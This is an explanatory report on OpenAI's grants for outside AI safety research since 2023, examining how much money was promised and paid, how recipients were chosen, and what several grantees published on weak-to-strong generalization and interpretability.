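# OpenAI's grants for outside safety research since 2023, and what became of them

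## What OpenAI promised outside researchers, and how follow-through can be checked

Since 2023, OpenAI has offered money, free use of its models and fellowships to outside researchers who work on AI safety. The two best-known offers, both from 2023, are the $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program, announced in June, and the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The announcements are easy to find, but it is often much harder to establish whether the money was paid, who received it and what they did with it, partly because the name "OpenAI" covers two legally separate organisations with different duties to publish.

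OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organization took its present form on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a duty to advance its stated mission and to consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation controls the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* that the two boards largely overlap and that a 26% stake in the company accounts for most of the Foundation's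 worth.

Anyone can trace the larger grants made by OpenAI's nonprofit through its Form 990, a yearly public tax return that lists them by recipient and amount. The company files no comparable public return, so its grants can't be traced this way.

### Why a developer pays outsiders

Much of what OpenAI offered to fund concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of its December 2023 programme, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code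 is safe to run.

Three lines of research on this problem come up again and again in what OpenAI paid for:

- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge AI outputs that are too complex to check unaided. One version has two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. OpenAI hoped it might lead to a lie detector for AI.
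- Weak-to-strong generalization is an experimental stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. Researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one and measure how far the stronger model surpasses its teacher.

OpenAI hired its own staff for this work and also paid outsiders, partly because few people worked on the subject. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the people trying to make AI more capable already formed a group "quite large relative to the alignment community". He also said that experts disagreed about the most promising directions in alignment, which is a decent reason to fund many groups with different ideas. The Fast Grants accordingly required no previous experience in alignment.

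A second reason appears in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team. OpenAI wrote there that it would consider the problem solved only once the evidence had convinced the wider machine learning and safety community. That requires enough people outside the company, with enough access to models, to check the evidence. For cybersecurity, OpenAI instead said it wanted defenders to benefit from new AI capabilities before attackers did.

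OpenAI also has self-interested reasons to make these grants, though it does not state them. Grants create goodwill and help with recruitment. The July 2023 announcement ends with a job advertisement aimed at good machine learning researchers who have never worked on alignment, and five months later OpenAI sought much the same people for its Fast Grants.

Some of the support came as API credits instead of cash. These are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through the API, the paid connection that lets other people's software call the models. Credits suit a researcher who needs to run thousands of queries, but they can't cover a student's rent or be spent on a competitor's model. They also presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, since OpenAI mostly gives up computing time. A promise of a thousand dollars in credits is therefore different from a promise of a thousand dollars in cash,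 even where an announcement adds them into one total.

### The July 2023 announcement

The Fast Grants grew out of an internal project. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a cofounder of the company. OpenAI used the name "Superalignment" for both the team and the problem it would work on, which was how to align AI systems much smarter than people.

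The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align its more capable successors. OpenAI thought that to trust such a system it needed a training method that still worked on tasks people cannot evaluate, ways of searching the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and a test of the whole procedure. For the test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their techniques detected the misalignment. Leike told Filan that the first system could work on small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment to run after a paper, and would not need long-term goals of its own.

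OpenAI gave itself until mid-2027, four years, to solve the core technical problems, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fix the pledge to what OpenAI had in July 2023, though its capacity kept growing. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* gives the company's own figures, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Even if OpenAI already had the whole 0.6 gigawatts in July 2023, a fifth of it would be 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 2025 total. The share would be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received compute close to the promised scale.

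OpenAI made the compute pledge to its own staff, but the pledge is relevant to the outside grants because the same people made both. Leike and Sutskever are listed as contributors to the Fast Grants announcement.

### The programmes and their size

The two large programmes of 2023 offered the following. The fellowship was the part of the Fast Grants meant for graduate students.

| Programme | Announced | Sum | Form | Who selects |
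|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | June 2023 | $1 million | API credits, direct funding or equivalents, in steps of $10,000 | OpenAI |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | Grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals | OpenAI |
| Superalignment Fellowship | December 2023 | $150,000 per student, under the Fast Grants | One year: $75,000 stipend, $75,000 for compute and research | OpenAI |

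OpenAI also made grants for work on public input into AI, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and on moral judgement. It later added grants for research on mental health and on children, and in 2026 a Safety Fellowship. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project are pooled funds run by other bodies. Several donors pay into them, and a separate body chooses the recipients. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, also has its own safety money, under a programme called AI Resilience.

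Ten million dollars is a large sum for a university laboratory but a small one for OpenAI. Storyboard18 reported that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had confirmed annualized revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Annualized revenue is a projection that OpenAI makes by combining revenue from active subscriptions with recent product usage scaled up to a year.

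In late September, news reports put the 2026 figure at about $70 billion. Documents that OpenAI shared with its backers then showed close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026); the higher number had apparently included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. Friar confirmed the lower figure for the end of September in an interview. The latest figure, $50 billion at the end of November 2026, is unconfirmed. It comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

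Actual sales offer a rough check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be $40 billion, and because sales were growing fast, a projection from the end of the quarter should be higher.

Fast Grants money is very unlikely to have reached anyone before 2024, so that year's revenue is the fair comparison. The full $10 million is about 0.17% of 2024's $6 billion, or about fifteen hours of revenue. At the late-2026 rate, it is less than two hours. These ratios measure the scale of the grants but are weak evidence of how generous OpenAI was, because revenue doesn't account for expenses and OpenAI has run heavy losses throughout 2026.

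### Five stages of follow-through

Follow-through here means how far a promised grant got through five stages: the funder announces it, awards it, pays it, and reports on it, and the researchers publish their work. The kind of evidence differs by stage, and it is incomplete for all five.

The evidence for what OpenAI announced is its own posts, which are reliable on what it offered and on what terms, but much weaker on amounts. A "$1M fund" sets a ceiling on what OpenAI may give away, and the cybersecurity post doesn't specify whether a given recipient will get cash or credits. The Fast Grants post names Schmidt as a partner but not how much of the $10 million was his.

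The best evidence that a grant was awarded is a list of recipients from the funder. Such lists are feasible. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits that were to share $50 million from its People-First AI Fund, which supports community groups, the arts and local journalism. Where OpenAI published no list for a safety programme, the next best evidence is an announcement by the recipient's university. University press offices tend to publicise large grants to established professors. They have little reason to write up $10,000 in API credits, and independent researchers have no press office. Universities also normally announce an award when they win it, so an announcement cannot show that the whole sum later arrived.

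Form 990 is the strongest evidence that a grant was paid, but it doesn't cover every grant in detail. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, the form's Schedule I covers grants that the filing organisation itself made to recipients in the United States, and it lists organisations that received more than $5,000. Grants to recipients abroad go on a different schedule, where the IRS asks for information by region of the world, so a British or Canadian university might be hard to identify even if OpenAI's nonprofit paid it in full. Grants and credits from the company would normally not appear on either schedule.

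The totals still set an upper limit on what the nonprofit can have paid. OpenAI's return for 2023 shows $2,641,712 in grants, up from $363,333 the year before. For 2024, Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, which summarizes the filing, lists 22 grants worth $7.6 million. So the nonprofit cannot have paid out the full $10 million of the Fast Grants during 2024, even if it funded nothing else that year. The totals alone don't show whether the rest came from the company, came directly from Schmidt, was paid in a later year, or was never paid.

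The filing for 2025 shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit also launched its first $50 million People-First AI Fund that year, so the increase is poor evidence of more safety research. The report appeared in December 2026, eleven months after the year it covers ended, and grants paid during 2026 will presumably take as long to become public. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page collects the returns from 2016 onwards.

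Readers can check whether OpenAI **reported on its grants** by looking for later posts in which it describes what its grantees did. The tax return adds a little, since the IRS requires a filer to describe in general terms how it monitors the use of its grants, for instance through periodic reports, but the filer can do that without mentioning any results. Funders tend to write about the projects that went well. When a funder writes nothing, the projects may have failed, or the person in charge of the programme may have left.

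**Published by the researchers.** Academic papers usually name their funders. An acknowledgement of an OpenAI Fast Grant is good evidence that OpenAI made the award, and fairly good evidence that it paid, even if the recipient appears in no list or tax return. The lack of an acknowledgement is much weaker evidence that there was no grant, because some funded projects fail and produce no paper, others take years, and authors sometimes forget a funder. Acknowledgements seldom give the amount, and when a paper names several funders, readers usually can't tell which one paid for the result or whether the researchers would have done the work anyway.

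## The Superalignment Fast Grants: money, terms and selection

OpenAI took applications for the Superalignment Fast Grants from 14 December 2023 to 18 February 2024. The $10 million was to cover both grants of $100,000 to $2 million each and student fellowships of $150,000 each.

OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, or by 17 March 2024. It aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. If it kept to that timetable, grantees received their first payments by about mid-April, a month before OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

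### How much of the money was Schmidt's

OpenAI did not publish Schmidt's share of the $10 million. A commenter on an internet forum claimed, without giving a source, that at least half of it came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was merely publicising and administering the grants.

The public statements from the time don't establish how much Schmidt contributed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, who helped set up the programme, thanked Schmidt for his support without mentioning a sum. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says only that "a portion" of the funding was coming from him.

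OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit's Form 990, shows $5,023,159 in contributions. The nonprofit had received $1,611 the year before, and its return for 2024 shows $4,433 the year after. The increase came in the year OpenAI announced its $10 million programme with Schmidt, but the filing does not disclose the source, as Fortune (2024) noted. The nonprofit also listed alignment research among the things it supported in 2024, which is consistent with Schmidt's half arriving in 2023 and going out as grants the next year.

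However, another line in the 2023 return doesn't fit the simplest version of this story. To show that it qualifies as a public charity, the nonprofit has to add up the amounts by which each donor's gifts over five years exceeded 2% of total support, or about $836,000. Gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities are excluded. OpenAI entered zero. If the entry is correct, Schmidt did not give the nonprofit $5 million personally or through a private foundation, though he could have given it through a publicly supported charity, such as one that manages giving accounts for wealthy donors. The entry could also be a mistake, the $5 million could have come from someone else, or Schmidt could have paid the company or the grantees directly, in which case his money would not appear in the nonprofit's return.

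Half therefore seems a reasonable guess for Schmidt's share, but the forum comment is the only support for the "at least" in "at least half." If the guess is right, OpenAI itself contributed about $5 million, or roughly 0.08% of its annualized revenue for 2024.

### The cancelled prizes

OpenAI originally planned to award some of the money as prizes. In the week of the launch, Collin Burns, a researcher on the Superalignment team, gave a talk called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI has put online. Burns said OpenAI would offer more than $2 million in prizes over the following year for the best work building on the team's forthcoming paper, plus $7 million in grants for that and other areas of superalignment. According to a note above the transcript, OpenAI has since dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

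The two sums add up to more than $9 million, so OpenAI had already planned to spend most of the $10 million, and possibly all of it. The change must have come quickly, because OpenAI's post about the paper, published later that week, mentions the $10 million grants programme but no prizes. The summary by Best of AI still refers to people who receive "grants and prizes".

Outside researchers as a group lost nothing when grants replaced the prizes, but the money went to different people on different terms. The prizes would have gone only to completed work on weak-to-strong generalization. Payment after the work is done suits researchers who already have a salary and a computing budget. A grant pays in advance, which is more useful to a newcomer with neither, but the funder has to choose recipients before seeing any results. OpenAI was trying to attract newcomers, so grants were probably the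 better fit.

### The terms

OpenAI intended the application to be short and advised applicants to describe their background, their concrete research plans, and why the work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence. Applicants could attach or link to longer material, and one person could take part in several applications.

The term that mattered most to universities was probably the cap on indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university keeps for administration and facilities. OpenAI limited these to 10% of direct costs, so a $200,000 grant would provide about $181,800 for research and $18,200 for the university. At a 50% rate, which is fairly ordinary for federal grants to American research universities, the university would keep about $66,700. The cap left more money for research, but a university could refuse to accept it, and OpenAI told applicants to check with their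 institution first.

After preliminary approval, OpenAI would ask the applicant to confirm some details, carry out its final checks and send a grant agreement. It published a template for the agreement but expected to negotiate different terms often. With universities, it expected the money to count as a "gift". In university accounting, a gift normally comes with few conditions, while a sponsored research contract obliges the university to deliver specified work. Giving the money as a gift probably helped OpenAI move fast, since universities can take months to negotiate contracts. It also left OpenAI with little power to insist on anything afterwards.

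OpenAI asked little of grantees after the award. They were to send a brief progress email every quarter and a write-up at the end, which would usually just be the paper. OpenAI also expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them publicly available. This expectation matters most to outsiders, since the emails went only to OpenAI.

Applicants for multi-year grants had to break down their budget by year and give dates for their milestones. In some cases, OpenAI would pay one year at a time after a "lightweight review of progress". Later payments on those grants therefore depended on the grantee's progress and on OpenAI still having staff to review it.

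OpenAI generally hoped to pay the fellowship's $75,000 for compute and research directly to the students, so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it. The fellowship was for one year "in the first instance", and OpenAI hoped to continue the programme if it went well. Students who needed more computing power could apply for an ordinary grant. The nonprofit reported in its return for 2024 that it had not made more than $5,000 in grants to individuals, either in the United States or abroad, so any direct payments to students that year must have come from the company, from Schmidt or from some other source.

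OpenAI also planned to put grantees in contact with its researchers by inviting them to a Slack workspace with its staff and other people working on alignment, and by holding office hours. For a newcomer, this contact may have been worth nearly as much as the money, but it depended more than the rest of the offer on particular people staying at the company.

### What OpenAI wanted studied

OpenAI named weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight as its main interests, and then added a list of further topics:

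- honesty, meaning whether a model reports what it actually believes;
- the faithfulness of chains of thought, meaning whether the reasoning that a model writes out reflects how it really reached its answer;
- adversarial robustness, meaning whether a model still behaves well when somebody designs an input to make it misbehave;
- "evals and testbeds", the tests that researchers use to measure what models do and to try out alignment methods.

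The list was explicitly not exhaustive, and it is hard to think of much technical alignment research that would fall outside it.

Scalable oversight tries to improve people's checking of a model's work, while weak-to-strong generalization accepts the limits of that checking. In OpenAI's description of the research directions, people supervise the model on easy tasks that they can evaluate, and researchers try to ensure that the model generalizes as intended to hard tasks that people can't evaluate.

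In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post published on the same day as the grants announcement, OpenAI said it was "especially excited" to fund work related to weak-to-strong generalization.

### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's first paper, used the following procedure for any given task:

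1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher. Have it label a fresh set of examples, which it will get partly wrong.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels, errors included. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do at its best.

The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, so it might copy the mistakes too and end up no better than the teacher. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. The flawed labels may be enough to indicate the task, and the student could then use what it learned in that earlier training to do it.

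To measure where the student ends up between these outcomes, the team defined the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. In his talk, Burns quoted accuracies of roughly 60% for the teacher and 80% for the student trained with the team's improved method. He gave no figure for the ceiling, but if it were 85%, the student would have gained 20 of a possible 25 points, for a PGR of 0.8.

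PGR can be slightly misleading. If the ceiling in this example were 95% instead of 85%, the same student would have a PGR of only 0.57, even though its accuracy hadn't changed. If the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, the denominator is tiny, so small errors in measurement matter a lot. With a teacher at 83% and a ceiling at 85%, one percentage point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. A student with a high PGR can also make many errors, and the one here with a PGR of 0.8 still gets one answer in five wrong.

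Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute varied by seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task. One was a set of 22 standard language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions. On these, a GPT-4 student trained by the ordinary method on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. To discourage the student from learning the teacher's mistakes, the team then added a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions, even where these contradict the teacher. With this term, the student typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

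The other tasks were chess puzzles and reward modelling. In chess, the best method was to work up in stages, with the small model teaching a medium-sized one, which then taught a larger one. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of a chatbot's answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. On this task, the students recovered much less of the gap and the confidence method did not work. This is a weakness in the results because reward modelling was part of how companies aligned their models at the time, whereas the language datasets were only convenient tests. The paper therefore presents its methods as proofs of concept and does not recommend deploying them.

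OpenAI's post described the results slightly more favorably than the results themselves warranted. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that the student trained with the confidence method performs "close to GPT‑3.5‑level", but further down it wrote that the student typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Both statements are about the language tasks only.

People at the talk raised two objections that seem to me harder to answer than the mixed results.

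One person asked whether prompting the large model, without weak labels, would work as well. Burns replied that prompting was competitive for the largest models but clearly worse for smaller ones, and that he expected prompting to break down in the future. So for GPT-4 on some tasks, the weak teacher may have contributed less than the PGR indicates.

Another asked how anyone would know, without correct answers to compare against, whether a model had generalized as its supervisors intended. The experiments can't settle this directly, because calculating the PGR requires the correct answers. Burns suggested checking whether the training labels fit several quite different ways of generalizing, and distrusting the model if they do. This was an idea for later research, which the team had not shown to work.

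Burns and colleagues also described two ways their set-up may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, so it may imitate its human supervisors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model. GPT-4's training text was also full of examples of people doing these tasks competently. No such examples will exist for tasks that no human can do, so the relevant knowledge may be harder to draw out.

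Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher quoted in AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to*, said that superhuman models will probably have abilities researchers don't know about, and asked how alignment could work then. But he applauded OpenAI for moving from speculation to experiment. That is a fair assessment of the paper's historical importance. Its percentages describe models from 2023, but it gave academics an experiment they could run on small models with modest budgets, just as OpenAI was offering to pay them to do it.

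### Selection

OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or about 1.9%, according to the University of Virginia's announcement of a $200,000 award to one of its computer scientists. Both numbers look rounded, and a university press office has some reason to stress how competitive an award was, but the office presumably got them from OpenAI, and there is no obvious reason to doubt their rough size. It is unclear from the announcement whether the 50 include the student fellowships.

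If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on 50 awards, the average was $200,000, the same amount the Virginia researcher received. The smallest grant on offer was $100,000, so the 50 awards totaled at least $5 million if OpenAI kept to its advertised range. Very large grants must have been rare, because a single award of $2 million would have left an average of about $163,000 for the other 49.

OpenAI's selection process is much less clear than the number of proposals it chose. Its pages for applicants describe what makes a good application but don't name the reviewers or give a scoring system. If the reviewers started after the deadline and kept to the four-week promise, they had to assess about 135 proposals every working day. At that pace, most proposals could have received only a quick reading unless there were many reviewers.

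People argued online about the application form. Some wanted OpenAI and other funders of alignment research to add questions that would make applicants think harder about matters they tend to neglect. A critic replied that this is how a fast grants programme becomes like the National Institutes of Health, the US government's funder of medical research, whose applications are notoriously laborious. The critic thought the questions should only help identify the best applicants as quickly as possible, and that the proposal greatly underestimated the burden of the extra work.

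The selection figures mostly support the critic. One more hour per proposal would have taken applicants 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and nearly all of that time would have been spent by people who got nothing. A proposal was worth only about $3,700 to its author on average ($10 million divided by 2,700), so a few extra hours would have been enough to put off good researchers with other options. But a short form also makes it easier to submit a weak proposal, which somebody then has to read, and each mistaken award cost about $200,000.

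A funder can avoid most of this trade-off by asking for more only from applicants who pass a first round. Five extra hours from each of the best 200 would total 1,000 hours, compared with 13,500 if everyone had to do it. OpenAI already handled the paperwork this way, leaving the detailed checks and the grant agreement until after preliminary approval.

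## What the Superalignment grantees produced

University announcements and acknowledgements in papers provide fairly firm evidence for four of the roughly 50 Fast Grants. They also mention a fifth award, which probably came from the same programme.

### The awards

The University of Virginia announced a $200,000 award to Yu Meng, a computer scientist who planned to study how models can learn from data that is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled, as data from human supervision often is. Meng also planned to study how training should change as human knowledge changes, and to compare training data from people with data from AI systems.

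Chien-Ju Ho's project is closely related. Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports a $133,000 grant to study how and when weak human supervision might improve strong models. The university did not name the programme, but this was probably a Fast Grant, because the sum falls within the advertised range and the subject is the one OpenAI was most eager to fund in that programme. The university compared the project to learning chess, where a weak player might learn more from someone slightly better than from a world-class player, whose games reach positions the weak player will rarely meet. The analogy covers only part of the problem, because the teacher in it is still better than the pupil.

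At Oxford, the money went to engineering professor Philip Torr's group for research on interpretability. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant would fund the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. The article does not give the amount.

The other two awards appear in papers' acknowledgements. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) thanks OpenAI for a "Superalignment Fast" grant that partially supported the project, but doesn't specify which author held it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one author with the initials RS acknowledges Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant", which could be an ordinary Fast Grant or a student fellowship.

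| Recipient | Sum | Topic | Source | Programme named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Meng, Virginia | $200,000 | Learning from imperfect supervision | University of Virginia | Yes |
| Philip Torr's group, Oxford | Not given | Interpretability | University of Oxford | Yes |
| One or more of Hunter Lang and David Sontag (MIT) and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan (Northwestern) | Not given | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization | Lang and colleagues | Yes |
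| "RS", probably at Stanford | Not given | Not given | *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | "Superalignment grant" |
| Chien-Ju Ho, Washington University | $133,000 | Weak human supervision of strong models | Washington University in St. Louis | No |

Four awards would be 8% of the 50, and five would be 10%. Both figures are minimums, since a systematic search of several years of acknowledgements would very likely find more awards. The two known sums total $333,000, about 3% of the $10 million.

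The five awards are also unlikely to be representative. All seem to have gone to people at universities, although OpenAI also invited nonprofits and independent researchers to apply. None is clearly for scalable oversight, one of OpenAI's three main interests. This doesn't show that OpenAI neglected the subject, because about 45 awards are missing from the table.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

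In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, strong students often outperformed their weak teachers. Lang and his two coauthors wanted to explain why such a student doesn't simply copy its teacher's errors, even though copying them would give it a perfect score on its training labels.

Lang and colleagues separated two effects. In what they call pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the teacher on the examples that the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on examples for which the teacher gave no label at all. Their main experiment is small enough to follow in full:

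1. The task is to decide whether a film review on the website IMDb is positive or negative.
2. The teacher is a rule based on two words. If "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", the rule labels the review positive. If "horrible" occurs more often, it labels the review negative. In a tie, which includes every review with neither word, it gives no label.
3. The student starts from SentenceBERT, an existing language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers train a simple classifier on top of those numbers, using only the reviews that the rule labelled and treating its labels as correct.
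4. The researchers then compare the student's answers with the true ones. They train the student five times and report the worst result.

| Reviews | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, not labelled | No answer | 16% |
| Positive, not labelled | No answer | 29% |

The student made roughly a third as many errors as its teacher on the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, without being told which labels were wrong. It did slightly worse than the teacher on the positive reviews that the rule had labelled, and much better than chance on the reviews that the rule could not label.

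Suppose one review calls a film "an incredible waste of time" and another calls its film "a horrible waste of time". Both are negative, but the rule labels the first positive and the second negative. SentenceBERT gives the two reviews similar numbers because they mean nearly the same thing, so a simple classifier will have difficulty giving them different labels. If the mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours like this, the student can copy the teacher's mistake only by mislabelling the neighbours too, which would lower its score on the training labels. It scores better by labelling all of them correctly.

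The choice of student is therefore very important. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student that only counts words. It could match the teacher's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", without learning anything else.

Two reviews are neighbours if one is a plausible rewording of the other. For any set of correctly labelled reviews, we can calculate the share of all mislabelled reviews that have a neighbour in the set, and divide it by the share of all correctly labelled reviews that are in the set. If the set contains half of the correctly labelled reviews, and 40% of the mislabelled ones have a neighbour in it, the ratio is 0.8. The *expansion*, c, is a number that this ratio exceeds for every sufficiently large set on which some possible student would be both correct and consistent across rewordings.

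Let α be the teacher's error rate on the reviews it labelled, and let d be the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. For a student that always gives the same answer to rewordings of the same review, the theorem simplifies to:

student's true error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

If c is zero, the limit on the student's error is d + α, which holds for any student and so doesn't show that the student corrects its teacher's mistakes. As c rises, the limit falls and can drop below α, the teacher's error, in which case the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

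For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured c at 0.848 and d at 0.12. The simplified formula gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272), or about 9%, which is below the teacher's 11%. A tighter version in the paper gives 5%, against an actual error of 4%. For positive reviews, c was 0.497 and d was 0.29, so the limit is about 37%, above the teacher's 33%. The theory therefore predicts an improvement for the negative reviews but does not guarantee one for the positive reviews, which matches the results.

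This improved on earlier theory. For a teacher that is wrong 11% of the time on both kinds of review, a previous bound by Fu and colleagues puts the student's maximum error at 39% on the labelled reviews, so it could not explain why the student beats the teacher. It also counts every unlabelled review as an error, although guessing would get about half of them right. Other earlier results required students to be completely consistent on nearly all inputs, which real models rarely are. Lang and colleagues proved versions of their theorems for students that only need to give most reviews the same answer as most of their rewordings.

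The measurements of c are less solid than the theorems. Lang and colleagues generated rewordings with a paraphrasing model that they prevented from writing either of the two key words. When a rewording had to contain the right key word, they asked GPT-4 to write it. Finding the set with the lowest ratio would take far too much computation, so they trained classifiers on many different samples and used the lowest ratio they found. The true minimum could be lower, in which case the limits of 5% and 37% would be too optimistic. The researchers acknowledge that this search is a heuristic and that their experiments are limited in scope.

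Measuring c is a bigger problem if the aim is to supervise superhuman models, because researchers need correct answers for at least a sample of the examples to know which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Someone raised the same difficulty at the talk on OpenAI's 2023 paper, and the theory doesn't remove it. A two-word rule is also a very crude stand-in for a human supervisor, whose mistakes may have correctly labelled neighbours less often. If people systematically misjudge a whole category of tasks, a model might have no correctly labelled neighbours to learn from.

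Based on this theory, Lang and colleagues proposed a framework for training better students. It involves finding a representation with high expansion, then fitting the student to the teacher's labels while penalising it for giving different answers to rewordings of the same text. They did not test the framework as a training method.

### Interpretability at Oxford

Venhoff has coauthored at least three papers on the subject the Oxford grant was meant to fund, but none of them credits the grant in its main text.

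All three are about a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers often interpret activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild them from a limited number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a name or a tone of voice. It is hard to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one, because nobody has a list of the features that a model really uses.

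Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, built an approximate answer key for simple tasks. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The researchers know which facts matter in this sentence (who received the drink, who gave it, and the order of the names), so they can look for the places in the model where changing one of them affects the answer. They computed a direction in the activations for each fact from 10,000 such prompts, and these directions serve as the answer key.

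The researchers then edited the activations, such as by replacing the direction for one name with the direction for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, edits made with the answer key worked more than 90% of the time. Edits made with two publicly available autoencoders did much worse. When the researchers tried to change the giver or the order of the names, altering as many as 16 features usually had little effect. Results were somewhat better on another task, continuing a repeated pattern, with Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. For one group of edits, altering 16 features succeeded 40% to 50% of the time.

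One weakness of the study is that it didn't train a separate autoencoder for every relevant part of the model, as a full test would require. Venhoff and colleagues instead took autoencoders trained on the sum of everything the earlier layers had computed and used them to rebuild the output of individual parts. This shortcut may explain some of the poor results, but it probably isn't the main cause, because their results on the sentence task largely match those of an earlier study that did train separate autoencoders. The tasks are also extremely simple, but if researchers can't reliably use these features to change one name to another, they have little reason yet to trust them to detect something as complicated as lying.

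#### Turning backtracking up and down

Venhoff then moved on to "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could control particular habits in that reasoning, such as expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, or backtracking (abandoning one approach for another).

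They used smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 thinking model. Thinking models of this kind wrote 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and used a larger share of them to backtrack and express uncertainty.

To find the direction for backtracking, the researchers had the models work through 500 reasoning problems and asked GPT-4o to label each part of the reasoning. They averaged the activations where the model was backtracking and subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get a *steering vector*. They estimated which layer the vector affected most, then added it to the activations at that layer while the models worked on 50 new problems, which made the models backtrack more. Subtracting it made them backtrack less. The same method increased and decreased two other behaviors, expressing uncertainty and testing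 examples, in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

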